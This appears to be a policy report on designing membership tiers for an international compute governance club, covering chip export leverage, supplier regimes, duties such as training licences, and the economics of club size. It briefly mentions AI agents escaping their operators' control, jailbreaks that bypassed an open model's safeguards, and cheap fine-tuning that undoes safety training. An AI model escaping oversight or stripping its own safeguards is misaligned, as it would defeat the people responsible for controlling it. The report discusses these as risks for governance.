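# Designing membership tiers for an international compute governance club

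## What a compute club is and what its designer must decide

A compute governance club, or compute club, is a group of states that shares access to advanced AI chips, or to computing done on them, on agreed conditions and limits that access for everyone else. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. In return for access, members take on safety and security duties, such as licensing their AI developers and tracking their chips. No full compute club exists yet, but the United States and several allies already restrict exports of AI chips, and groups of states have run common export rules for nuclear and missile technology for decades. Since 2023, researchers have published designs that would combine these two approaches.

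### Why states can govern chips at all

An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. A government can seize chips because they are physical objects, but it can't take back a dataset or a published algorithm that anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the basic case for governing chips, which rests on four properties.

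Large concentrations of chips are easy to detect. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day) takes thousands of chips, usually in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Its owner needs permits and a power supply, and most such buildings are visible from above.

A developer must either own a chip or rent time on it, and the chip's holder can also exclude others by cutting off their access. Because two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment, compute is what economists call a private good. Club members can share a standing right to buy or rent compute. This right is a club good because several members can enjoy it together and exclude non-members.

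Chips can be counted, and engineers can measure their speed, memory and connections, so a rule can set a numerical limit that an inspector can check.

Finally, the supply chain depends on very few firms. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch firm ASML alone built the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines on which TSMC relies, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Those shares date from 2024 or earlier, and a designer should check them again before relying on them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares this concentration with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.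 The key firms are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could in principle cut off the supply. Doing so would affect few other high-end chips, since state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than one per cent of the total.

This case is strong when applied to training frontier models and much weaker elsewhere. Running one copy of a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a thief can copy the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) like any other file. A club that acts after a dangerous model has leaked therefore has much less to withhold. An inspector who finds a data centre also cannot tell from that alone what its owner is computing there.

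Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Withholding chips therefore delays a capability but rarely prevents it for good, and any threshold in a club's rules will need regular revision. Belfield acknowledges that his scenarios would be much less compelling if scaling stopped producing gains or if developers learned to spread training over many small sites.

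### The supplier regimes

States have long experience of controlling a technology that few of them make. A supplier regime is an arrangement in which such states agree on rules for exporting it. Five come up repeatedly in the debate on compute:

- Western states formed the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and it had 17 members when they wound it up in March 1994.
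- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), by its own account of 2026, began in 1975, covers nuclear material, equipment and technology as well as goods with both nuclear and other uses, and has 48 participating governments.
- The Australia Group first met in June 1985, coordinates export controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, and now has 42 countries and the European Union as members.
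- The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to control exports of missiles, drones and their technology, above all systems that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and it has 35 members.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement followed CoCom in July 1996 with 33 founding members, covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, and has 42 members by the count of the Arms Control Association.

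The four surviving regimes are weaker than the word "club" suggests. MTCR members have affirmed that membership does not entitle a state to another member's technology. An NSG member that imports nuclear goods must give the same assurances as an outsider, and each government decides on its own export licences. Members gain a voice in the rules and a share of the information. Adherents, the states that follow a regime's rules without joining it, get less. The NSG, for example, grants them no rights or privileges.

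A compute club would promise its members access to compute. That gives a state with nothing to sell a reason to join, which the older regimes never had to provide, but it also obliges the suppliers to deliver. The nearest precedent is a condition that NSG members adopted in 1992. Before a state without nuclear weapons can buy significant new nuclear supplies from them, it must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear activities. Eligibility depends on the buyer's conduct, whether or not it belongs to the group.

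### What the main proposals make access depend on

Ho and colleagues list controlling AI inputs among the tasks of an international body, and they name getting states to take part as one of its main problems. Three proposals would use trade to address this problem.

The earliest proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), relies least on chips. It proposes that states set up an International AI Organization to certify whole jurisdictions rather than firms or projects. Under the standards it sketches, a state would license frontier models above a set amount of training compute, the firms that train at that scale, and data centres with more than roughly 1,000 high-end chips. Participating states would refuse imports whose supply chains contain AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. They could also choose not to export chips to uncertified jurisdictions,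 but certification alone would not guarantee that a jurisdiction could buy them. A small state without an effective regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, which would make it easier to join.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club centred on chips. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with states that would otherwise miss them, and keeping non-members from undercutting either effort, using tools such as export controls on chips and cloud computing. A member that breaks any of these commitments risks expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. Sharing benefits compensates members for the burden of regulation, but O'Keefe notes that a state could collect chips and model weights, then leave and keep them. Some of the benefits he lists carry less of this risk than others. A member with subsidised use of a model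 in someone else's data centre loses it when the host cuts the connection, whereas cash can't be taken back once paid.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which forbids its parties to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards cover the material. Under Belfield's proposal, an International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and audit states against them, and participating states would sell large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to states that pass. He would introduce this in four steps. First, suppliers give each chip an identity and log its transfers, and reports from six companies would be enough to start. Second, they assign responsibility for every chip along the chain of sale and conduct random audits. Third,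 they build security features into the hardware. Fourth, they withhold chips from states that stay out. A state that comes into compliance can return. Belfield grants that many would resent a second NPT that again divided states into haves and have-nots, and he names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might.

None of this has been put into practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists Belfield's agreement among current policy proposals, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the opposite starting point, talks between the United States and China.

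None of the three trade-based proposals has formal tiers. Trager and colleagues' scheme only distinguishes certified states from uncertified ones, O'Keefe's treats every state as a member unless it has been expelled, and Belfield's supplies chips only to states that meet its conditions. Grading is a minor point in each. Trager and colleagues mention in a footnote that the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, sorts weak jurisdictions into a "grey" and a "black" list. Belfield notes that suppliers could sell chips with restricted networking, which are hard to combine into a large cluster, to states they would not trust with ordinary chips. O'Keefe distinguishes states that pay into benefit-sharing from states that draw on it, but gives them the same membership.

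An all-or-nothing membership rule is simple to state, but it treats a friendly state with a weak regulator the same as a hostile one. It also leaves the club with a single penalty that may be too severe to use. Tiers are meant to fix both problems, but these texts offer little guidance on designing them.

### Which aim the club serves

Governments and researchers give three reasons for controlling chips, often in the same breath.

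One purpose is to keep a lead over a rival. Belfield reads the US chip controls of October 2022 this way, as mainly an attempt to limit the ability of adversaries, particularly China, to buy or build the best chips. A second purpose is to secure supply, so that no member loses access to chips or the materials for them in a crisis. Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains, has this purpose. The third is to reduce the danger from advanced AI itself. The dangers O'Keefe has in mind include a system that helps somebody engineer a pathogen and AI agents that escape their operators' control.

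The same instrument can serve any of these aims. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that US export controls already make access conditional, and takes the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule as a sign that Washington would tie market access to verifiable compliance. What members must comply with depends on the aim, and so does whom the club should admit. A club meant to keep its members ahead should exclude a strong rival, however carefully that rival regulates its laboratories. A club meant to secure supply should admit any state with a useful mine or factory, however it supervises AI. A club meant to reduce danger gains most from admitting the states that could build the most dangerous systems, provided that others can verify what they do.

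This report judges a design by how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI, not by whether it lengthens one country's lead or steadies the price of chips. Those other aims still matter as motives, because a government may join to secure its chip supply or compete with a rival, and accept the safety duties as a condition of membership. If the designer ignores these motives, no government will join.

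### Stable and credible

A club is stable when its members stay and outsiders do not undo it. Economists who study coalitions use a stricter test, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. For chips, outsiders deserve as much attention as members. If a supplier outside the club sells what the club refuses to sell (known as backfilling), exclusion loses its force and membership starts to seem not worth its duties. O'Keefe concedes that his scheme would be seriously weaker without China if China succeeds in building an independent chip industry.

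A club is credible when states believe its promises and threats, which depends on whether they expect the suppliers to want to carry them out. A seller that cuts off a large customer loses money and perhaps an ally, and the customer knows this. The customer also keeps the chips it already has. Belfield responds that chips go out of date within years or even months, so a state that loses access soon falls behind the frontier. This argument is sound for states that want to compete at the frontier, but weaker for those content to run older models.

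Stability and credibility can conflict. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can earn a certificate. Punishment would then be the default, and a government that wanted to spare an offender would have to use political capital to do so. This makes the threat far more credible, but it also requires more of the founders. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade that reduces the agreement to its weaker form, if it survives at all.

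### The designer's decisions

The choices build on one another, and a sensible order is this:

1. What the club withholds and what it asks in return. Chips, rented computing and hosted models differ in how easily a supplier can take them back.
2. How many members and tiers will hold together. Belfield needs the active participation of only a small group of supplier states, while O'Keefe would open the door to most states willing to accept the terms.
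3. Which classes of membership to create and how to admit states to them. The NSG considers whether an applicant can supply the goods on its lists (or lies on their transit routes), a test that would keep most of the world out of a compute club.
4. What to keep from the tiers that governments have tried for AI chips since 2025, and what to drop.
5. Who votes and how the members change the rules. The NSG and the MTCR both decide by consensus, which lets one government hold up a revision while the chips move on.
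6. How to check compliance and when to move a member down a tier. The MTCR has no common verification at all.
7. Where China and the states without chip industries belong. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be for democracies only, and Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China the likelier start.
8. How to write the answers into one charter, and whether that charter survives a member that cheats, a supplier that backfills or a founder that walks out.

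## Listing what the club can withhold and what it asks in return

A club can bargain only with things its members control and can refuse to others. Seven benefits are worth considering: chips, the machines that make chips, rented computing power, access to frontier models, defensive cyber tools, safety information and investment. For each one, the designer needs to know who controls it, whether outsiders can get it anyway, whether one member's use leaves less for the others, and how soon it loses value.

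### Seven benefits

The United States has the most leverage over chips, because American firms design most of the world's AI processors, although Taiwan manufactures them. Buyers who avoid Nvidia often buy another American product instead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that Broadcom doubled its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in a single quarter.

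Governments can withhold chips from outsiders, though some still reach them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. Assuming a price of about $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or about a quarter of a 20,000-chip training cluster. Members also compete with one another for supply. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that firms seeking a US licence to sell H200s to China must certify that the sales will not materially delay American orders.

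How fast a chip loses value depends on what its owner wants. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a club granted a member a fixed amount of computing power each year, the member's share of new capacity would fall to 40 per cent of its starting level after one year and 16 per cent after two, without anyone voting to cut it. Quotas should therefore rise on a schedule, or the charter should express them as shares. A state that only wants to reach a given capability is in a better position, since algorithmic progress lets its existing chips do more each year.

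Chipmaking equipment keeps its value far longer. Firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States make the critical machines, and there are so few buyers that an outsider's order stands out. Each machine can serve only one factory, but few members would compete for one because most have no factory that could use it. Equipment is the most valuable item on the list to withhold but a poor reward, because a state that can make its own chips no longer needs the club. The United States began restricting equipment sales to China in 2019, three years before it restricted AI chips. China has responded with heavy spending, including close to $100 billion through a state fund for its chip industry, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The founders should agree on equipment controls first, because these largely determine how soon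 an outside supplier can undercut the club on chips.

States without data centres of their own can still rent computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2024 count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (the sites from which cloud companies rent out servers), and only 30 of those offered graphics processors. Both the company that runs a site and the government of the country where it stands can cut off a customer. Cloud companies already meter usage for billing, and Tang and Tran point out that these companies could in principle withdraw access in real time. Members compete for rented computing, as they do for chips. The benefit ends when the rental does, except that customers can download and keep the weights of models they have trained. Buyers can also get around exclusion. Tang and Tran call cloud access the path of least resistance for buyers shut out by chip controls,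 and they cite reports that customers linked to China rented through intermediaries in permissive countries.

Access to frontier models comes closest to a pure club good. A few developers, most of them American, control it. Serving one more member takes only some additional computing, and the developers can close an account in seconds. They can cut off access only while the model stays on their servers, since nobody can recall a copy of the weights. Access also loses its exclusive value within months, as developers elsewhere publish models that are nearly as good.

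Defensive cyber tools can lose their value as a membership benefit within months. In spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that about five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills from the Chinese firm Zhipu AI.

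The repairs that come out of such work also benefit people outside the club. A patch to a common browser protects everyone who installs it, but it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart and colleagues write that Epoch AI's researchers had GLM-5.3 work backwards from Firefox patches that had not yet reached users, and that the model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. The benefit a club can reserve for members is therefore advance warning. It should share even that generously with non-members, because an attacker can use a badly defended network abroad to get into a member's own.

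Developers and government testing institutes hold most safety information, such as evaluation methods and incident reports. Sharing this information doesn't use it up, and although a holder can keep it secret at first, it won't stay secret for long once it has circulated. A warning about a flaw is useful only until the flaw is fixed, while a good test stays useful for longer. A club meant to prevent a catastrophe gains nothing when a laboratory outside the club repeats a known mistake, so it should publish most of this information and withhold only details that would help an attacker.

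Investment is the last benefit the club can withhold. Companies, state funds and development banks control it, and money spent in one country is not available for another. The sums can be very large. The deals that the United States announced with Saudi Arabia in May 2025 included over $80 billion of AI investment across the two countries, according to CNAS. But the investor loses much of its leverage once a data centre is built. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) reports the argument of those who would keep data centres at home, which is that a host government has physical access to the site, making theft easier, and could seize the whole facility, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Rich countries outside the club also have their own money to invest. Saudi Arabia, facing limits on the chips it could buy from the United States, put $400 million into Zhipu AI, which went on to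 release GLM-5.3. Investment is therefore a real inducement for poor states but a weak one for the Gulf states.

These points favour starting new or doubtful members on services, because a supplier can stop rented computing and hosted models the same day. With chips, it can stop only future shipments, and a factory or data centre stays in place once built.

### How much leverage the suppliers have in 2026

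By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10 per cent to China, and about 18 per cent to all other states together. Most of the states that a club would hope to attract are therefore bargaining over a small share, which the United States, as the main supplier, could increase by giving up a moderate part of its own. If nine percentage points of the total had gone to these other states instead of the United States, their share would have risen by half and the US share would have fallen by an eighth.

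The value of what the club can withhold also depends on what China could sell to a state that the club refuses. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that American licences would let Chinese buyers purchase just under one million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026. That puts China's expected output for the year below 500,000. According to CNAS, the United States agreed in 2025 to let the United Arab Emirates alone import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips every year.

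The Chinese chips are also harder to use at scale. Tang and Tran write that the H200, a generation behind Nvidia's best, generally keeps an advantage over Huawei's Ascend series in software, networking across large clusters and performance per watt, though the gap narrows in systems tuned closely to the Chinese hardware. Winter-Levy argued in 2024 that Beijing was unlikely to export chips while its own developers were short of them. The February 2026 production estimate suggests that this argument still held at the start of the year.

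The club's leverage may not last long. Running a trained model requires less powerful hardware than training one, and Winter-Levy expected China to become competitive first in hardware for running models. Beijing is also protecting the domestic market for its own chip manufacturers. Tang and Tran cite reports that officials approve some imports of foreign chips only if the buyer also buys a minimum amount of domestic ones. They also warn that each new condition on access gives the buyer another reason to build its own supply, which shortens the period in which the condition has any force. This applies to any club, so a designer should ask for only the duties that matter most.

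### Why a free model weakens the threat

Chinese developers already supply the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, but China's factories cannot yet supply AI chips in volume.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Among earlier flagships, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) was 130 days behind, so these releases show no steady trend.

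Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports about four months, based on Epoch AI's average and Mozilla's own analysis of how long a task open and closed models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity as of October 2026. All of these comparisons use publicly released models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, so open models are probably further behind the best systems in existence. By these figures, a state that relies on free models alone is roughly three to seven months behind the best closed models it could otherwise rent.

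Suppose the club tells a state that it will get no more chips until it regulates its AI developers. The state would lose whatever it could do with the new chips that it can't do without them. Training a frontier model takes the largest cluster, but a state that uses a free, open model avoids that expense because someone else has already paid it. The state then needs chips only to run the model, and it may already own enough of them or choose a smaller version that fits on ordinary servers. The loss is slight for everyday work. Mozilla finds that both open and closed models can do tasks of less than eight hours, and that open models reach the range of eight to twelve hours about four months after closed ones.

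The threat to withhold chips is still effective against a government that wants to run thousands of AI agents at once or serve a whole population, because that takes many chips however the government obtained the model. The club can no longer deny such a government the capability entirely, but it can limit and delay it. This is a serious loss for a state with industrial or military ambitions and a minor one for a state that wants a decent model in its ministries.

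Free models also carry some of the dangers that the club exists to reduce. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attacks, but the same techniques failed against the protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so their comparison needs a neutral check. Their view of GLM-5.3's strength has outside support, since the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated it the most capable open-weight model in cyber operations. Refusing chips to a state does nothing about a model that its citizens have already downloaded. Amazon's release shows that the problem can also come from inside the club. If members' own firms publish models a few months behind the frontier, the club needs a rule about testing those models before their weights are released, because chip quotas do not cover this.

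### Six duties to ask for

Everything else depends on a register of large data centres, because a government cannot regulate how chips are used if it does not know where they are. The host state would record each site above a set size, along with its owner and capacity, and report changes to the club.

The second duty is to license training runs above a compute threshold. The club could use the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ such operations a second at its 16-bit peak. At 40 per cent of that peak, a training run needs 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days, to cross the threshold. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would take about two weeks, and a site with 1,000 would take more than nine months. A register that starts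 at 1,000 chips of this class would therefore include any single site that could cross the threshold quickly.

Developers can evade both rules by splitting the work across many small rentals. Some members of the working group behind Tang and Tran's memo suggested that if a developer could split a job across ten clusters, cloud companies would have to start monitoring at a tenth of the nominal threshold, or 10²⁴ operations under the European rule. Companies would then have to compare behaviour and payment details across accounts, which would bring lawful researchers and start-ups under closer scrutiny. Other members thought a threshold aimed at frontier training could stay narrow, since typical research uses far less compute. The dispute matters for states with many cloud customers, which would receive most of the complaints.

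A compute threshold also misses small changes to a finished model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment in which ten training examples and less than $0.20 in fees undid a model's safety training. A club therefore needs a third duty, to evaluate models before release. For an open-weight model, the evaluation has to cover what happens after someone removes the safeguards. The fourth duty is to protect model weights from theft wherever a copy is stored, including in a foreign data centre. The fifth is to report serious incidents to the other members quickly enough for them to act.

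The last duty covers re-export and remote access. A buyer must not resell chips to a barred user or let one rent them. The working group thought this "quite doable" for data centres overseas, because the supplier can make the export conditional on screened users, approved locations and auditable records. Limits on foreigners who rent computing inside the United States raised harder legal questions. Verifying compliance with any of these duties is a separate problem.

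### What states and companies accepted in 2026

Two agreements show how many of these duties governments and companies took on when nobody offered them chips in return.

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies should set up. The company monitors its models in training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor checks again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers.

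The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies the day after the signing.

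| Duty | Paris Call | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Register large data centres | No commitment | Not among the four layers |
| License large training runs | Compliance with national safety standards, but no licence and no threshold | Companies monitor their own training |
| Evaluate before release | Common evaluation framework; developers support outside testing "where appropriate" | External auditor checks the company's controls |
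| Protect model weights | No specific commitment | Not among the four layers |
| Report incidents | Alerts between governments and companies, with no deadline | Reports go to the company's board |
| Control re-export and remote access | No commitment | Not among the four layers |

The companies agreed to measures they can carry out internally, some of them substantial. Developers who signed the Paris Call promised mechanisms to shut a model down, even during training and internal use, and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. But nobody agreed to anything about chips. Nvidia signed the Accord, but its four layers cover the behaviour of models and not Nvidia's sales.

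Neither text contains a penalty, and the Paris Call sets no shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc reports. Under the Accord, companies are expected to fix the problems their checks reveal, and the internal team and the board committee are responsible for seeing that they do. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The Accord has since gained deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place. Stan lists no deadline for the auditors to finish their work or for the companies to fix what the auditors find.

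Who signs an agreement matters as much as what it says. The United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call. Only two of the five governments that could together cut off the supply of AI chips, the Netherlands and Japan, appear on the Dutch list. The Accord covers most of the leading American developers but places no duty on any state.

This lets a designer sort the duties by how readily members will accept them. Several leading firms have already signed up to outside audits, incident alerts and shutdown mechanisms, so a club can make these its entry level and expect little resistance. Nobody accepted data-centre registers, training licences or limits on resale in either agreement, so the club has to offer access to compute in return for them. States do accept some of these duties under pressure from a supplier. An American licence for H200s, for example, obliges the buyer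 to disclose its prospective remote users. But the United States imposes that condition unilaterally and can drop it without other countries' agreement.

### Who owes which duty

The signatories of the Paris Call accepted that responsibility depends on an actor's role in the AI ecosystem. The same principle works for states, which fill four roles in a compute club:

- A chip supplier makes AI chips or the machines behind them. The Netherlands, home of the lithography firm ASML, would license exports, record where each shipment goes and refuse buyers who fail the club's conditions.
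- A home of frontier developers has jurisdiction over the firms that train the most capable models. The United States would license large training runs, see that developers test their models and guard the weights, and pass on reports of incidents.
- A data-centre host has large clusters on its soil, often for foreign customers. The United Arab Emirates would register its sites, make operators identify whoever rents them, and secure the buildings along with any weights inside.
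- A user buys or rents computing for its own needs. Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Call, would stop the resale of any chips it imports and report incidents, and would owe little else.

A state can hold several roles and would then owe the duties of each. The United States holds all four.

Tiers could follow these roles. The duties would then fall where the risk is, and no government would have to say that it distrusts another. But if role alone set the tier, the Emirates would rank with every other host, and suppliers worried about espionage or seizure there would not ship 500,000 chips a year on those terms.

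The other possible basis for tiers is trust. Winter-Levy describes a "strategy of control" that would confine the most advanced technology to a handful of close American allies and leave out India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the Emirates. This reassures the suppliers, but it sorts states by friendship and gives little weight to what they do with the chips. Norway would rank far above the Emirates even if it never built a large cluster, and the Emirates, despite its five-gigawatt campus, would have no seat and no duties.

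CNAS proposes something between the two. It would keep frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, supply less powerful computing to partners elsewhere, and let the Gulf states host large data centres under security conditions. The proposal's stated purpose is American leadership, but its structure would also suit a club concerned with safety. A state's obligations would depend on its role, while how much it receives and how closely others inspect it would depend on how far it is trusted.

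The drawback is complexity, since four roles and only two levels of trust already make eight classes, more than most governments would want to negotiate or explain to their parliaments. A charter can avoid this by making trust the only basis for tiers and listing each role's duties in a schedule that applies in every tier. States also change roles, and a user that wants to become a host should take on a host's duties before the first large shipment arrives, because the supplier has the most leverage while it still has the chips.

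## Working out how many members and tiers will hold together

Every state that joins a compute club helps to pay for it and makes it harder to run. Economists have a standard method for weighing these effects to find the best size for a club. This method works fairly well for chips but badly for safety, because careful members also make outsiders safer, and the outsiders take on no duties in return.

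### When one more member costs too much

James Buchanan set out the theory in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). He wanted to bridge the gap between purely private goods and purely public ones, which everybody shares. An account by Essential Scholars (2023) uses the example of a swimming pool. More members lower each member's cost, but they also crowd the pool. The best number of members and the best pool size depend on each other, so Buchanan solved for both together.

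Let X be the size of the shared good and s the number of members, all identical. Membership is worth b(X, s) to each of them, and they split the cost C(X) equally. Each member's net benefit is then

b(X, s) − C(X)/s.

One more member lowers everyone's share of the cost by about C/s². It also lowers the benefit to everyone by −b_s, the cost of crowding, where b_s is the change in b when s rises by one. The club should go on admitting members while the saving is larger, and stop where

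−b_s = C/s².

Suppose the club costs 100 to run and crowding from each entrant reduces every other member's benefit by 1. Then s² = 100, where s is the number of members, so the best size is 10. If each entrant reduces the others' benefit by 4, the best size falls to 5. The club should also expand the good it provides until one more unit costs as much as that unit is worth to all the members together, which is the condition s × b_X = C′(X).

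Fraser and Hollander's *On Membership in Clubs* makes congestion part of the definition of a club good. In a compute club, the most serious kind of congestion is leakage. Each new member adds customs posts, resellers and data centres through which chips or model weights could reach a barred user. If every member had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious leak each year, the chance of at least one in a given year would be 18 per cent for a club of 10 and 55 per cent for a club of 40. Decisions also slow down as membership grows, especially where every member has a veto.

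Chips are scarce too. If the club only divided a fixed stock of chips worth V, each member would get (V − C)/s, which shrinks with every entrant, so the founders would want as few members as possible. This is another reason to start newcomers on hosted models.

However, Buchanan's condition leaves out the club's purpose. Suppose each entrant's careful conduct makes every other member safer by an amount worth 3. Each existing member's gain from admitting another state is then C/s² + 3, which exceeds a crowding cost of 1 at any size, so the members should want every state to join. But a state that stays outside gets the same 3 from each member's careful conduct without paying anything.

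### Why most states would stay out

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how far this can shrink a club. The game has 20 identical states. A state that accepts the club's duties loses 10 units of benefit, but it makes all 20 states safer, itself included, which is worth 3 units to each. Each acceptance therefore creates 60 units of benefit, but the state that accepts receives only 3 of them, less than the 10 it loses, so no state would accept alone.

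In the standard version of this game, each state first decides whether to join, and the members then choose together whether to carry out the duties. If they do, each of the k members earns 3k − 10.

| States carrying out the duties | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 20 | 50 | – |

Three members would lose by going ahead, so they don't. Four members gain 2 each. If one of the four leaves, the other three give up and everyone gets nothing, so all four stay. A fifth state stays out because it gets 12 outside and only 5 inside. For the same reason, any club of five or more loses members until four remain. The 20 states end up with a total net benefit of 200, when they could have had 1,000.

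Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar result for treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In one of his models, states decide once whether to sign; in the other, they interact repeatedly. In both, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

The general warning is more reliable than the exact number four. If the benefit from each contributor rose from 3 to 5, two states would be enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so the theory predicts that a more valuable goal produces a smaller club. Burger and Kolstad tested this with human subjects in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* (2009), but found that coalitions grew when the benefits were higher. People cooperate more readily than the theory predicts, but it is less clear whether governments do, so a designer should not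 rely on governments doing so.

### A benefit that outsiders cannot have

Access to compute can make joining worthwhile because the club can deny it to outsiders. A state that joins pays 10 and gains 3 from its own contribution to safety, a net cost of 7. It benefits from the safety other members provide whether or not it joins. A members-only benefit worth at least 7 to each state is therefore enough to keep all 20 in the club. The general participation condition is that the members-only benefit must be worth at least the cost of a state's duties minus its own share of the safety it creates.

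The best-known attempt to put figures on this idea is Nordhaus's (2015) *Climate Clubs*, which proposed that members keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus modelled 15 regions under 44 combinations of target price and tariff, and looked for coalitions in which no group of regions could gain by changing sides together. With no tariff, no region joined. At a target of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, a 3 per cent tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, the tariff had to be about 5 per cent. At $100, some regions stayed out even at 10 per cent, the highest tariff he tried.

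At middling tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target. Cutting emissions cost so much that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which hardly hurt them because few members were levying it. A compute club could make the same mistake by setting its training thresholds too low, since a lower threshold brings more developers under supervision. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals that would start oversight at thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. At the low end, supervision might cost so much that fewer countries join and less supervision takes place overall.

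In one of Nordhaus's examples, most of the gain from joining his club comes from collecting its tariff. The United States is deciding whether to join, with a $25 target and all other high-income countries already in. Without a tariff, joining would cost it a net $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 per cent tariff, staying out would cost it $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion, because it could then tax imports from the countries still outside. Together, these two effects turn the loss into a gain of $44.1 billion. Without the $36.7 billion, the gain would be only $7.4 billion.

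A chip supplier that refuses a customer loses a sale and collects nothing. Nordhaus warns against penalties that "penalize the penalizer", such as European sanctions on Russian energy companies, and refusing to sell chips is another example. His results support the general claim that exclusion can hold a large club together, but they overstate how willing chip suppliers would be to exclude anyone. A compute club could add its own tariff, but Nordhaus thought that his would require changes to trade law, and his model assumes that outsiders never retaliate.

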